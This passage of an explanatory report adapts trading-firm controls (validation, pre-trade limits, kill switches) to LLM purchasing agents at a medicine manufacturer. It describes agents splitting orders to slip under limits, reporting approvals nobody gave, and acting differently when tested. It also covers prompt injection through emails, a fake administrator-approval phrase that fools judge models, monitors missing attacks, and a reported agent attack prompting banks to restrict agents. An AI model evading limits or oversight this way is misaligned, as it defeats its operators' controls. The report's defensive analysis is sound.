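GMP already allows for processes that vary. Drapeau's examples are human operators and cell-based laboratory tests, which give slightly different readings each time. Manufacturers set limits for both in advance, measure performance against them and keep monitoring, without requiring identical performance every day. On this view, the manufacturer should run its agent many times and accept it if it fails rarely enough.

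The manufacturer first has to define what counts as a failure. For a lactose order, it might be the wrong material, an unapproved supplier or a quantity more than 10% away from what the stock plan calls for. The manufacturer then runs 300 simulated orders that resemble the real ones. If none fails, it can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%. (This limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs without a failure.) An agent that places 2,000 orders a year could still get up to 20 wrong. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

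This is better evidence than a demonstration that one run repeats exactly, and it fits the draft annex's requirement for statistical confidence. But the test cases must resemble the agent's real work. An attacker who hides instructions in an email is looking for the case the testers left out, so a failure rate measured on ordinary emails is almost useless for predicting how the agent will handle such an attack. The runs must also be independent. If the agent saves a false note about a supplier, the next 50 orders may all go wrong for the same reason, and 300 tests that each began with an empty memory would not have revealed the problem.

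A failure rate also cannot explain a particular order. If a batch of tablets fails and the manufacturer suspects the lactose, knowing that the agent chooses correctly 99% of the time is little help. The investigators need to know what the agent did when it placed that order, and rerunning it may give a different result.

Validation evidence is weaker still if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently at work.

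### Test cases the model may have seen

A test is also misleading if the model has seen the answers. Camera developers can lock their test images away before training begins, but an LLM's provider trained it on a huge collection of text that the deployer cannot search. Drapeau argues that a manufacturer can't prove the independence that the draft annex requires, because its test cases, or very similar documents, may have been in the training data.

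Firms usually test a trading strategy on past prices, but a model trained after those prices appeared may remember what happened next. Ren and colleagues cite one study in which LLM trading agents' Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) fell by 51 to 62 percent in the period after the models' training data ended. Another study found that models could recall exact past values of economic indicators and share indexes, and that telling them to ignore what they knew did not help.

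The manufacturer should test the agent on events that happened after the model's training data ended. Providers' stated cutoff dates are not exact, but in one study the 2026 models' knowledge ended three to six months before the stated date, so events after the stated date were still new to them. The manufacturer's deviation reports are confidential, so they probably never reached a public website or the training data. It should still keep them out of the agent's memory and document store until the tests are over.

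### Human review in place of testing

The draft annex allows a firm to test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but the firm must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. It must also keep records of the reviews, and for some processes the person may have to check every output. Drapeau thinks any future use of LLMs in critical work will most likely depend on this arrangement, with firms having to prove more about the reviewer when they can prove less about the model.

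Reviewers who check outputs one at a time can miss a pattern of errors. The compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026). A client used an AI tool to classify the risk of deviations, and the quality team approved each classification. A later review found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool did not find words such as "sterile", it gave a low score. Some of those deviations should have been rated high risk, but each rating had looked reasonable on its own.

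The manufacturer could guard against this by comparing a few months of the agent's drafts across sites, products and types of deviation. It could also plant errors in some drafts, such as an invented reference, an altered temperature or a cause the evidence does not support, and count how many the reviewers catch. Drapeau recommends testing reviewers this way, under realistic time pressure, over general training in AI risk. He would tie a reviewer's qualification to a particular task and version of the system, so a reviewer who passed with last year's model might have to requalify for this year's.

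Whether the work is critical also depends on the task. In European Pharmaceutical Review, Adam Cross of the software company Octave gives summaries of deviation reports as an example of non-critical work that the draft would allow. Deciding the cause of a deviation or its risk to patients is much more likely to count as critical. The manufacturer could let the agent assemble the timeline and retrieve similar past cases while a member of the quality team writes the classification and the conclusion. The agent would then have less influence on the decision, although a timeline that omits an important reading could still mislead the person relying on it.

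### Changes the deployer makes

Validation covers the system the firm tested. The draft annex would have firms assess every change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and justify any decision not to retest. Trading firms must retest after each material change, and must time-stamp, approve and record it. ESMA defines a material change as one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. The table lists the changes that ESMA says should prompt a firm to consider new tests, with equivalents for the purchasing agent.

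| Type of change | ESMA's examples | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | New instructions on when to reorder |
| Execution behaviour | Order types, or how the algorithm splits an order | Permission to divide a purchase between suppliers |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Buying packaging as well as lactose |
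| Risk controls | Thresholds, alerts or kill switch logic | Raising the €50,000 limit |
| External dependencies | A new provider or data feed | A different stock system |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining a machine-learning component | A new version of the model |

None of these rows clearly covers an agent's memory. Each saved note can change later decisions, but no one files a change request for it. Under the draft annex, an agent that learns from its notes might count as a dynamic model even though the LLM inside it never changes. The manufacturer could avoid the question by making the memory read-only and having a buyer approve any additions.

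ESMA also warns that small changes can add up to a material one that nobody has tested. For example, the agent might handle 97% of its test cases correctly at validation, and the manufacturer might accept any edit to the instructions that lowers this score by less than one percentage point. Six edits that each lower it by 0.9 points would bring the agent below 92% without breaking the rule. The firm might not notice the individual losses, since chance alone can easily move the score by a point when there are 300 test cases. It should compare each new version with both the previous one and the one it originally validated, and run the full set of tests after a fixed number of edits.

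### Changes the provider makes

Many providers of hosted models let customers select a fixed version by name. The manufacturer should use one instead of a label that always points to the newest model. Drapeau notes that the provider can still change its own hidden instructions, safety filters and infrastructure, any of which might affect the agent.

The manufacturer can look for such changes by running the same tests regularly. If its agent normally fails 2% of cases, a weekly set of 200 tests will produce about four failures, or about ten if the rate rises to 5%. An alarm set at nine failures would go off by mistake in about 2% of weeks and would catch the rise to 5% in its first week about two times out of three. A smaller change would take longer to find, and a rare but dangerous new behaviour might never appear in the tests, so the manufacturer still needs advance notice from the provider.

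Large providers now release new models several times a year, while the trading rules call for a validation report only once a year. A deployer can keep using a validated version while the provider supports it, which is often sensible for GMP work even if a newer model scores higher on public tests.

If the provider is withdrawing the old version, the manufacturer must validate a replacement before the withdrawal date or stop using the agent. Software can check simulated orders, but someone has to read the deviation drafts, and 300 drafts at ten minutes each take 50 hours. The manufacturer should therefore keep its test cases ready to reuse, ask for a notice period longer than its validation takes, and make sure that its buyers can still order lactose by hand.

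## Setting limits that are checked before an agent acts

An agent that has passed validation can still place a bad order, because tests cover only a sample of the situations it will face in use. Conventional trading algorithms have the same weakness, which the trading rules address through pre-trade controls.

### The checks on a trading order

Rule 15c3-5, the US market access rule, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The SEC requires these brokers to set credit and capital thresholds in advance and to reject any order that would exceed them. If a broker allows a hedge fund $10 million of exposure and the fund has used $9.5 million, the broker's system must reject an order for $800,000, even if the fund could pay for it. The system must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes, such as those priced far from the current quote, and orders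 for securities the customer is not allowed to trade.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. Before the rule, some brokers relied on assurances from customers that the customers had suitable checks. A broker can now hand over specific controls only to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to run them. FINRA still finds firms that let an exchange or trading platform set their thresholds. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place.

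In the EU, Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five controls. The table shows a possible version of each for the medicine manufacturer's purchasing agent, which usually pays €3 per kilogram for lactose.

| Control | What it limits | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | How far an order's price may be from a reference price | No more than €3.60 per kilogram |
| Maximum order value | Price times quantity | €50,000 per order |
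| Maximum order volume | Quantity | 16,000 kilograms per order |
| Message limit | Messages sent to the market in a given period | 30 supplier emails an hour |
| Repeated execution throttle | How many times a strategy can run before a member of staff must re-enable it | Five orders a day |

Each control catches mistakes that the others miss. If the agent misread the price as €1 per kilogram and ordered 45,000 kilograms, the order would appear to cost €45,000 and pass the value limit, but the volume limit would stop it.

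ESMA expects a trading firm to apply all five controls to every financial instrument it trades by algorithm. A firm may leave out a control that does not suit its trading, or whose purpose another control already serves, but it must justify this in its annual self-assessment. It should not rely only on the trading venue's checks.

### Hard blocks, soft blocks and changes to limits

Under ESMA's guidance, trading firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks. A soft block has a lower threshold, so it warns the trader before an order reaches the hard limit. The manufacturer might set a warning at €40,000 and a hard block at €50,000.

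The trading, risk management and compliance functions should set the hard limits together and document how they did so. A trader cannot place an order above the limit just because a colleague agrees. The firm must first review the limit thoroughly, and risk management and compliance must take part in any change. Traders also must not split a blocked order into smaller ones to avoid the limit.

Temporary limit increases are a common weak point. FINRA has found that some brokers raised their limits during the day without approval or a recorded reason, and that some did not make sure the limits later went back to their old values. It recommends a formal process for these increases. For soft blocks, it suggests that staff write down why they released an order and that a supervisor review those reasons separately.

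A limit also has to fit the firm's business. ESMA expects firms to base their limits on quantitative data and to count how often each one is triggered. Firms should also consider whether generative AI or other non-deterministic technology produces the signals behind their orders, even if a conventional algorithm places the orders. The manufacturer could start with last year's purchase orders. If the largest legitimate lactose order was €42,000, a €50,000 limit leaves some room, but a €500,000 limit would almost never stop a mistake.

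### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit of the share index was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that should have shown the basket's value, but a data feed was down and the system had used a price of minus 1. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected to see.

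A window then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) states that 65 of them were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all". The hard blocks still stopped some of the orders. A second window showed a value of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

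| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to an algorithm to sell over the day | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

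The trader noticed the error and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after placing them. By then, an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a combined £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England.

The system had a soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million, but without market data it could only report that it could not find the value. The hard blocks applied to individual stocks, with a limit of $2 billion each, which was above the basket's average order of about $1.3 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one at $4 billion within two weeks and cut the limit for individual stocks to $250 million.

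Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended selling in a stock if its price moved by 5%. In March 2020 the firm raised the threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed the new figure until after the error.

FINRA recommends that firms have substitute data ready, such as the previous day's closing price, in case any data a control needs is missing. If the manufacturer's purchasing system has neither a current price nor a substitute, it should reject the order, since it cannot check whether the order is within the limit.

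### From orders to tool calls

Soft blocks were designed for human traders. If the manufacturer's purchasing system returned a warning to the agent, the model would process it as more text in its context. The model might then stop or repeat the order with the override switched on. A soft block on an agent should therefore pause the tool call and send it to a member of staff.

That person may click "OK" as readily as the Citigroup trader did. ESMA recommends requiring some active input to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. The manufacturer could ask a buyer to work out the order's value from the stock plan and type it in before seeing the agent's figure. The system would release the order only if the two figures roughly matched.

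Hard limits belong in software that the manufacturer controls and the agent's account cannot change, because an instruction to the model is much weaker. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a retailer. The agents had the company's policy in their instructions, but 66.3% of the airline agent's tool calls that changed something, such as a booking, broke the policy, as did 30.8% of the retail agent's. When a program outside the model checked each call against fixed rules, these figures fell to 2.6% and 6.9%.

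The program took its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. Likewise, if an order needs a buyer's consent, the purchasing system should check its own records for that consent, because the agent may report an approval that nobody gave.

An agent whose call is blocked can try something else and may still complete the task, whereas a wrong change to a database may be impossible to repair. In tests on the same airline tasks, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small programs that checked a call's details against the database could improve task success as well as safety. Yu and colleagues report that the success rate of one model, GPT-4o mini, rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with four such checks.

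### Splitting an order to stay under the limit

Suppose the purchasing agent decides that the manufacturer needs 60,000 kilograms of lactose and places an order for €180,000. The purchasing system rejects it because it exceeds the limit of €50,000 per order. The agent then places four orders of 15,000 kilograms at €45,000 each, and all four pass. The model may do this without intending to evade the rule, because smaller orders are an obvious way to get the lactose after a refusal that mentions a limit per order.

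Trading firms often split a very large order into smaller ones because placing it whole can move the price. ESMA calls the original the parent order and the smaller ones child orders. It expects firms to apply their value and volume limits to both, and to check that the child orders do not add up to more than the parent. The second check also catches an algorithm stuck in a loop that keeps sending child orders.

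The simplest equivalent for the manufacturer is a cumulative limit, for example €100,000 per supplier per day.

| Order | Value | Limit of €50,000 per order | Day's total if accepted | Limit of €100,000 per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €45,000 | Passes | €45,000 | Passes |
| 2 | €45,000 | Passes | €90,000 | Passes |
| 3 | €45,000 | Passes | €135,000 | Blocked |
| 4 | €45,000 | Passes | €135,000 | Blocked |

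The agent could still place the last two orders the next day or send them to a different supplier. The manufacturer could add a monthly limit and a limit across all suppliers, but those limits might block legitimate purchases in a busy month. Treating the need for lactose as the parent order would follow ESMA's approach more closely. If the approved stock plan calls for 12,000 kilograms, the purchasing system would reject any order that took the total above that, however the agent split the orders between days and suppliers. This would have stopped the first order of 15,000 kilograms. With only the daily limit, the manufacturer would have bought €90,000 of lactose before the block took effect.

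A spending cap can also fail if it counts costs too late. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which LLM agents overran their budgets, describes a cap that counts the cost of a call only after the call returns. Such a cap blocks the next call but not the one that breaks the budget. A similar gap can appear if two sub-agents place orders at the same moment. With €45,000 already spent, each could find that another €45,000 would fit within the limit, and together they would take the total to €135,000. The purchasing system should reserve the money before it accepts an order and handle reservations one at a time.

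### What a fixed rule can check

Some limits apply to things that are easy to count, such as money, kilograms, messages, recipients and deleted files. Other limits depend on meaning, and a simple count can't show whether an email misleads a supplier or whether a deviation report gives the right cause.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines this difference mathematically, using the example of an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. One rule caps the total the assistant can pay each recipient per day. Another forbids it from sending messages after the user has withdrawn access. A program can enforce both exactly if it has a reliable clock and keeps a record of earlier actions. A third rule forbids sending personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. The program can check the list, but deciding whether the text contains personal data requires a judgement that can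 be wrong.

Ray proves that a check before each action can enforce only rules whose violation becomes definite at a particular step. It can't enforce "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation," because the confirmation may still come after the payment goes out, and a check that blocked unconfirmed payments would also block those that were going to be confirmed. The manufacturer can often rewrite such a rule so that the check can enforce it. For example, it could refuse a second order to a supplier until the supplier had confirmed the first.

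A firm can also automate part of a judgement. A program can require every reading in a draft deviation report to appear in the temperature log, and every out-of-range reading in the log to appear in the report. The second check would catch an omission that a reviewer might miss. The program cannot tell whether a faulty door seal caused the deviation, so a member of the quality team still has to decide that.

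### Fixed rules compared with a second model

Where a fixed rule is not enough, a firm can have a second model judge each tool call. The second model can read an email and recognise a misleading claim that nobody anticipated, but it costs more and takes longer than a fixed rule. Yu and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system of this type, in which a model read the whole conversation before every call that would change something. That system added 74% to the average running time, while their fixed rules took microseconds. A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter for a lactose order, so the manufacturer should care more about how often the second model is wrong.

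Ray had 23 models rate 132 short instructions, some harmless and some written by attackers. Given one of each, the best model rated the attacker's instruction as riskier about 86% of the time, and the worst 66% of the time. When Ray looked for thresholds that would reliably miss no more than 5% of the attacks, the only one that qualified for any model was blocking everything. This is partly because there were only 35 attacks and half were set aside for testing, which left too few to show a miss rate below 5% even for a perfect judge. A firm that wants a trustworthy threshold will need many examples of bad calls, which it may not have.

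Ray also tested each of two small models as a gate in front of an agent, using 949 simulated tasks per model. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. One gate reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the agent completed 18% of its tasks instead of 25%. The other gate blocked only 12% of calls but let 30 attacks through, an improvement that could have been due to chance. Larger and newer models would probably do better.

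A more capable judge would still read text that an attacker may have written. When Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models in the test. A false claim of approval in an email cannot change a fixed limit of €50,000.

Even an accurate judge can produce too many warnings. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 emails a week, one of them misleading, and the judge catches 95% of misleading emails while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. Staff would review about 100 harmless emails for each misleading one and might soon start approving emails without reading them, like the trader with 711 warnings. The manufacturer could reduce the load by sending the judge only certain emails, such as those that discuss prices or quality. It should also let the judge stop a call but never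 release one that a fixed rule has blocked.

Fixed rules can block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. In a simulated banking test, Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before. No attacker received money, whereas 46.5% of attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded. But the rule also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill itself. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent sent the attacker's requested payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed. Similarly, if the manufacturer blocked payments to every new bank account, it would stop a fraudster who emails a false invoice but delay payment to an honest supplier that had changed banks.

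### Translating written policies into rules

Someone has to turn the firm's written policy into rules that a program can apply. Yu and colleagues used an LLM to draft the rules and found that many were unusable. For example, when given the instruction to authenticate the user before any action, the LLM wrote a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the tools needed to authenticate. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% for the shop because of structural faults.

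Other faults appear only in use. The researchers replayed their rules over records of past runs and found that one rule, in a set used for development, would have blocked 96% of a tool's calls in successful runs. The manufacturer could likewise test a new limit on last year's purchase orders before switching it on. If the limit would have blocked a third of them, either it is wrong or the firm has been breaking its own policy.

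*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes a stricter method for trading. A compliance officer writes a limit in English, and an AI system translates it into Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Whenever the agent proposes a trade, software generates a statement that the trade satisfies every limit. The trade goes ahead only if Lean can verify a proof of that statement. The paper motivates the design with the case of Knight Capital, a broker that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, and maps it to the thresholds and erroneous-order checks in Rule 15c3-5.

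The paper presents a design and a plan for building it, but no test results for the whole system. Its figure of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of a different program. A proof adds little to an ordinary comparison of two numbers when there is a single limit, but it could be more useful where dozens of limits interact.

Rule 15c3-5 probably doesn't bar a broker from using a second model to check orders. Rashie and Rashi argue that it does, because even a filter that stops 99.9% of bad trades leaves the broker without exclusive control. But "exclusive control" concerns who runs the checks, and the rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to prevent bad orders, not perfect ones. A broker would still find it hard to justify using a fallible model for a limit that simple arithmetic could enforce.

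The translation remains the weakest part of the design, as the paper acknowledges. One of its example rules bans trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital. If the system reads this as a limit on each trade, an agent can use all the capital in ten trades of 10% each, and Lean would correctly prove that each one complied.

### Rules about the order of events

Some policies concern a sequence of actions. The manufacturer might forbid the agent to order from a new supplier until the quality team has approved it, even if the approval takes months. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) found that models were poor at checking such rules by themselves. In one experiment, a model had to say whether one event eventually followed another in a long record. Smaller models made more mistakes once the two events were about ten steps apart, and as the gap grew,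 their answers became little better than guesses. The largest models coped with this simple rule but had similar trouble with more complicated ones.

The researchers had a model label what happens at each step, for example "supplier approved" or "order placed", and a conventional program then applied the rule to the labels. Even small models used this way matched or beat large models that judged the whole record alone. The models labelled between 77% and 99% of events correctly, depending on the model and the setting. The manufacturer could take many labels straight from its databases, which would avoid the model's labelling errors for those events.

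Alamdari and colleagues also tried to prevent violations. Their software sampled what the agent might do over the next three steps and intervened if a violation seemed likely. It could have the agent generate several alternatives and choose the safest, remind it of the rule, or take the next action from a model whose only instruction was to obey the rules. For every agent and setting they tested, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The settings were a delivery puzzle, a cooking game and simulated school science experiments, so the size of the effect in a purchasing department is unknown. The method doesn't rule out violations, so it can supplement a hard block but should not replace one.

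### How US banks tightened agents' permissions

A limit on tool calls works only if the agent has no other way to act. If the purchasing agent also held a password for the company's bank account, it could pay a supplier without going through the purchasing system. In their own work in consumer finance, Guda and colleagues found that agents received general accounts with far more permissions than any one task required, because the firm's systems for managing staff access had no procedure for defining what an agent needed. Reviewers later found permissions that nobody could justify.

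Reuters reported in *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening such permissions in November 2026, in response to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The banks had already been blocking outside companies' agents from making transactions in customer accounts. They now restricted their own agents' credentials and the systems those agents could reach, separated agents from critical systems, and kept test environments apart from daily operations. One source told Reuters that banks were also limiting how long an agent could keep working and putting passwords and records out of its reach.

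The report relies on unnamed sources and does not say how strict the new limits are, but the measures are sensible and most would suit the manufacturer. Its agent needs to read temperature logs when drafting a deviation report and to place orders when buying lactose, but never needs to do both in the same task. The manufacturer could give each job its own account, so that an agent following a malicious instruction in a supplier's email could not access the production records.

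## Stopping an agent

An agent can stay within all its limits and still do harm. The purchasing agent might place a few correctly priced orders every day for lactose the manufacturer does not need, and each order would pass the checks. Somebody must be able to stop the agent itself in such cases. The most detailed rules on stopping an automated system come from trading, where stopping is easier because exchanges accept cancellations.

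### What a trading kill switch cancels

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. Suppose an algorithm has offered 10,000 shares at €20 each and other traders have bought 4,000. This kill switch withdraws the remaining 6,000 from sale but does not undo the sale of the 4,000. The algorithm can send a new order a moment later unless the firm shuts the algorithm down too.

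Article 14 requires a firm to have separate arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and for managing the orders and positions it leaves behind. The firm must review and test these arrangements every year.

Article 12 requires a firm to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that if one algorithm goes wrong, the firm can cancel that algorithm's orders and leave the rest in place. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the firm can combine several switches and procedures instead of using a single button, provided that one decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. RTS 6 lets the firm choose who may make that decision, but the firm must have a documented policy on using the switches.

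Trading venues have kill switches too. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a venue cancels a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself. The venue also cancels orders when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue's operator or a regulator suspends trading. A venue can cancel completed trades when its own trading system malfunctions, but a firm cannot rely on that after its own mistake.

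The venue's switch still works when the firm's computers have frozen. The manufacturer could arrange a similar backup with its main suppliers. For example, they might agree not to ship an order if a named manager cancels it by phone within 24 hours.

### From an alert to a stop

Under Article 16 of RTS 6, a firm must monitor its algorithms in real time whenever it is sending orders. Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to the trader must do this. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it, and staff must then act as soon as possible. Regulators and trading venues must be able to reach these staff at all times, and the firm must test its contact procedures, including its out-of-hours procedures.

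ESMA says a firm might respond to an alert by stopping an algorithm from trading one instrument or serving one client, withdrawing the algorithm altogether, or using the kill switch. ESMA does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders. It also doubts that an IT department has the authority to challenge a trader.

The manufacturer could give the same two roles to the buyer who oversees the agent and to someone in finance or quality who does not report to that buyer. Both would need the authority to stop the agent without asking anyone first. If nobody can cover nights, the simplest solution is to run the agent only during working hours.

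A kill switch helps only if someone notices the problem. Some alerts can use simple counts. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tested a cap on the number of steps, a spending ceiling and a control that detects an agent stuck in a loop. None of these would detect a single misleading email, so a firm may want a second model to monitor what the agent writes, although such monitors miss a good deal. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic ran a monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so a monitor might do better on ordinary mistakes.

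### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty order system. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to an update that began five days earlier, when Knight started installing new code on the eight servers of its order router. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

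The eighth server still held an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting the program, which would no longer stop when the order was filled.

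| Time on 1 August 2012 | Events |
|---|---|
| From about 8:01 am | An internal system emails staff about an error it describes as "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 of these emails before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 am | The market opens. Senior staff see large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts. |
| During the next 45 minutes or so | Technology staff look for the fault while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven servers where it works, which activates Power Peg on those servers too. |
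| After about 45 minutes | Knight stops sending orders. It has made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 parent orders. |

Knight averaged about 1,500 trades a second, and its eventual loss came to roughly $10 million per minute of trading. It ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it did not own.

Staff could have prevented all of this by acting on the early emails, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Once the market opened, senior staff knew something was wrong but could not quickly tell which system was responsible, because the account received trades from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control linked that limit to the flow of orders. The screen staff were watching gave no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged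 when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no written procedure for such an incident. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without that guidance, they tried to repair the router while it was still trading, which made the problem worse.

A switch that only cancelled unexecuted orders would have done little for Knight, because the router would have kept sending new ones. Losses triggered automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but Knight had nothing similar for the router. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that desk's system to stop quoting prices after a trade, but did not consider whether its other systems needed a way to stop. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty and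 called the case its first under the market access rule.

The manufacturer can avoid Knight's delay by deciding in advance what justifies a stop. For example, it could instruct staff to stop the agent after three orders in one minute and look for the cause afterwards. A false alarm would mean a few hours of purchasing by hand.

### What has to stop

A trading firm's orders leave through a small number of connections to exchanges, and each exchange accepts a message that cancels an order. The purchasing agent acts through a purchasing system, an email account and a document store, which have no common cancel message. To stop it completely, the manufacturer has to do four things:

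1. Halt the model calls. The software around the model stops sending contexts to the provider. It must also discard any reply that arrives after the stop, since the provider's computers may still be working on the last request.
2. Revoke the credentials. This prevents the agent's accounts from placing orders, sending email or changing files, even if part of the agent is still running.
3. End the sub-agents and scheduled jobs. A sub-agent has its own loop and may continue after the main agent stops. A weekly stock check, or a rule that wakes the agent whenever a supplier replies, could start it again the next morning.
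4. Settle the actions that are half done. Staff find out what the agent had begun and finish or reverse each item.

In an emergency, the manufacturer should revoke the agent's credentials first. An agent that can no longer place orders or send email does little harm while staff look for its remaining processes. But revocation may not take effect at once, because many systems issue an access token at login that stays valid for an hour or so, and a program can keep using that token after the credentials are revoked.

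A more reliable method is to route every tool call through one gateway that checks a stop flag, a setting stored where the agent cannot change it. This gives the manufacturer something close to the trading firm's single exit. Hemingway recommends that such controls "fail closed", meaning that the gateway blocks the call if it cannot read the flag. The gateway cannot stop calls that bypass it, which is another reason to give the agent no other passwords.

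Some companies now sell this kind of control. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. The company says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

### Making an agent's actions easier to cancel

Even a perfect switch comes too late for an email that has already gone out. What staff can do afterwards depends on the action.

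| Action before the stop | What staff can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Order to a supplier | Ask the supplier to cancel | A cancellation fee, or a delivery nobody wants |
| Email | Send a correction | The recipient has read it and may have acted on it |
| Deleted file | Restore a backup | Changes made since the last backup are lost |
| Draft deviation report | Mark the draft as void | The draft stays in the record, as GMP requires |

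The manufacturer can improve its chances by delaying some actions. If its mail server holds each of the agent's messages for ten minutes, staff can still cancel them, much as a trading firm can cancel an unexecuted order. The document store can keep deleted files in a folder for 30 days before erasing them, and the purchasing system can send orders to suppliers once an hour, since an order for lactose can usually wait that long. A trading firm could not use long delays, because prices would move while its orders waited.

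The delay helps the manufacturer only if the gateway controls the queue, because an agent that can mark its own emails as urgent can skip the wait.

### Immediate and orderly stops

An immediate stop halts an agent wherever it is in a task, while an orderly stop first brings the work to a point where it is safe to leave. The trading rules require firms to be able to do both. Article 12 covers immediate cancellation in an emergency, and Article 14 requires that a firm can shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. If a firm that supplies most of the offers to buy a share withdraws them all at once, the price may fall sharply, so ESMA suggests gradual procedures alongside the kill switch.

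Stopping the purchasing agent immediately can leave an inconsistent record. Suppose the agent has emailed a supplier to confirm 12,000 kilograms of lactose but has not yet entered the order in the purchasing system. If it stops then, the lactose may arrive at a warehouse that has no record of the order. Letting the agent finish would avoid this, but if an attacker is controlling it through an email, every extra step gives the attacker another chance to do harm.

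The manufacturer can combine the two approaches by blocking every tool call that changes something, keeping the agent's accounts readable, and having a buyer complete or reverse the unfinished work. The agent should not wind down its own work if its judgement is the reason for the stop.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act similarly requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, which would be different for each use. For the purchasing agent, it might mean that no emails are waiting to go out, every order a supplier has received appears in the purchasing system, and every unfinished report is labeled "draft".

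The article is a better model for an agent than Article 12 of RTS 6 because it covers the whole system and the system's condition after it stops. However, it does not bind the manufacturer, whose agent is not high-risk.

The medicine rules don't require a kill switch. However, the 2011 version of Annex 11 requires manufacturers to have a manual or alternative system ready in case a system that supports a critical process breaks down. This backup also makes it easier to stop an agent, because staff will hesitate to use a kill switch if production depends on the agent.

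### When a stop instruction fails

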